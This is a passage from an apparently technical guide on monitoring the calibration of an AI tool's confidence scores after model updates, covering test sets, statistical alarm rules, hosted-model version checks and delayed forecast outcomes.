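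The question set should be private, because a new version trained on the questions would look better than it is. *ConfidenceBench* keeps its questions private for this reason, which means outsiders can't audit them. The set should also resemble real use. In Zhang and Yang's study, the small test set overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.11 on the larger set) and understated GPT-5.5's. A team can add recent questions each quarter and retire those whose answers have changed, such as a question about the length of a runway that has since been rebuilt.

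Most of the marking carries over between releases because the reference answers stay the same. People only need to check answers that differ in substance from the old version's. This check is still necessary because the new model's confidence doesn't reliably show where it has become worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would show this in five pairs of open models and found none that worked everywhere.

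The team should write down the pass mark before the test. A reasonable one requires each label's accuracy to stay on the same side of the point at which officers would act differently, and the AUC to fall by no more than a stated amount. Confirming a 90% label to within 5 points takes about 139 marked answers in that band. If the correction or the on-screen wording changes noticeably, the team should also repeat at least a small version of the user trial.

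### Watching the score in use

The simplest way to detect a problem after release is to compare the accuracy of the answers in a confidence band with the band's label. If answers labelled 90% are right 90% of the time, the standard error (the 95% margin of error divided by 1.96) for 100 such answers is 3 points. A fall to 80% would then be 3.3 standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce. With 25 answers, the standard error is 6 points, so the same fall is 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The table lists rules based on this calculation, expressed as numbers of errors.

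| Marked answers in the 90% band | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 errors | 3% | 38% |
| 50 | 10 errors | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 errors | 4% | 87% |

These figures treat the original 90% as exact. If it came from only 100 marked answers, both measurements have sampling error, and a fall to 80% is just 2 standard errors. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. For any one band, a team that applies the 100-answer rule every month has almost a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

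Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, offer a method that updates after every answer. It needs only the scores and the outcomes, so it works with a commercial model whose internals the team can't see. The team first chooses a change that it would want to catch, such as a halving of the odds that an answer is right. For a displayed probability $p$, that gives a lower probability

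$$q = \frac{p/2}{p/2 + (1-p)}$$

which is about 82% when $p$ is 90%. Each marked answer then adds an amount $W_t$ to a running total $S_t$ that never goes below zero:

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \ln(q/p) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \ln\bigl((1-q)/(1-p)\bigr) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

In the 90% band, a right answer subtracts about 0.10 from the total and a wrong one adds about 0.60. With ten errors per hundred answers, the right answers outweigh the wrong ones and the total stays near zero. With twenty errors, the total rises by about 4 per hundred answers. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, which a computer sets by simulating outcomes for a calibrated score.

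In Franck and colleagues' simulations, which processed one answer at a time, the alarm came on average 28 to 43 answers after calibration was lost. While the scores were still calibrated, false alarms came about 230 answers apart. The simulated scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A tool that mostly shows scores near 90% would probably take longer to set off the alarm, because a right answer in that range gives little evidence about calibration.

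Any such alarm needs a random sample of answers. If the team marks only the answers officers chose to look up, it will mostly see doubtful ones, and the tool will seem worse than it is. A sudden change in which answers officers look up could then set off the alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

### Hosted models and late outcomes

A team that runs a model on its own isolated network decides when the model changes. With a supplier's hosted model, a team can usually request a dated version, but Zhang and Yang caution that this does not guarantee unchanged weights. The supplier may also change hidden instructions or filters around the model.

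Running the same 50 questions through the model every night can reveal some of these changes. The tool compares the new answers and scores with stored ones. People have already marked the stored answers, so only answers that change need marking. If the average score moves by more than it normally does from night to night, the team hides the confidence scores from users and runs the full release check. This test can't detect a change in what users ask, so the team uses it alongside the sample of real answers.

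The contract with the supplier should require notice of model changes and a period in which both versions are available, because a team can't compare them once the supplier has switched the old one off.

Late outcomes are harder to deal with because every alarm described above assumes that someone soon learns whether an answer was right. A marker can check a runway length in a directory the same day, but the outcome of a forecast may take weeks. Suppose a tool makes ten forecasts a week in its 90% band, and each outcome takes six weeks to become known. If accuracy falls to 80%, the team needs ten weeks to collect 100 forecasts and another six to learn the last outcomes. By then the tool has made 160 forecasts, with about 16 more errors than it would have made at 90% accuracy.

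Early outcomes can also be misleading. If the tool forecasts that an attack will not happen before the end of the year, an error becomes known on the day of the attack, but a correct forecast can't be confirmed until the year ends. A team that counts outcomes as they come in will see the errors first and may withdraw a good score. It should wait until all forecasts with the same deadline are due, then count them together.

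In the meantime, the team can monitor the distribution of scores, the mix of question types and the accuracy of quick lookups, which can all be measured immediately. A change in any of these would be worth investigating. But even if all three stay the same, the forecasts could still have become less accurate, perhaps because an adversary has changed its behaviour. For tasks with slow outcomes, it makes sense to give each score an expiry date, after which the tool stops showing it unless enough new outcomes support it.

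If a score is hidden without explanation, officers may mistake the blank for a display fault or go back to judging answers by their fluency. A line such as "No score: this version has not passed its test for travel times" shows why the score is missing and for which task. Any record of past performance should be hidden at the same time, because it describes the old version.

By then, officers may have copied a faulty 90% into briefs and orders. If the tool has logged the model version and score with every answer, the team can find the answers the tool gave after the change, check the important ones first, and tell the people who relied on them.
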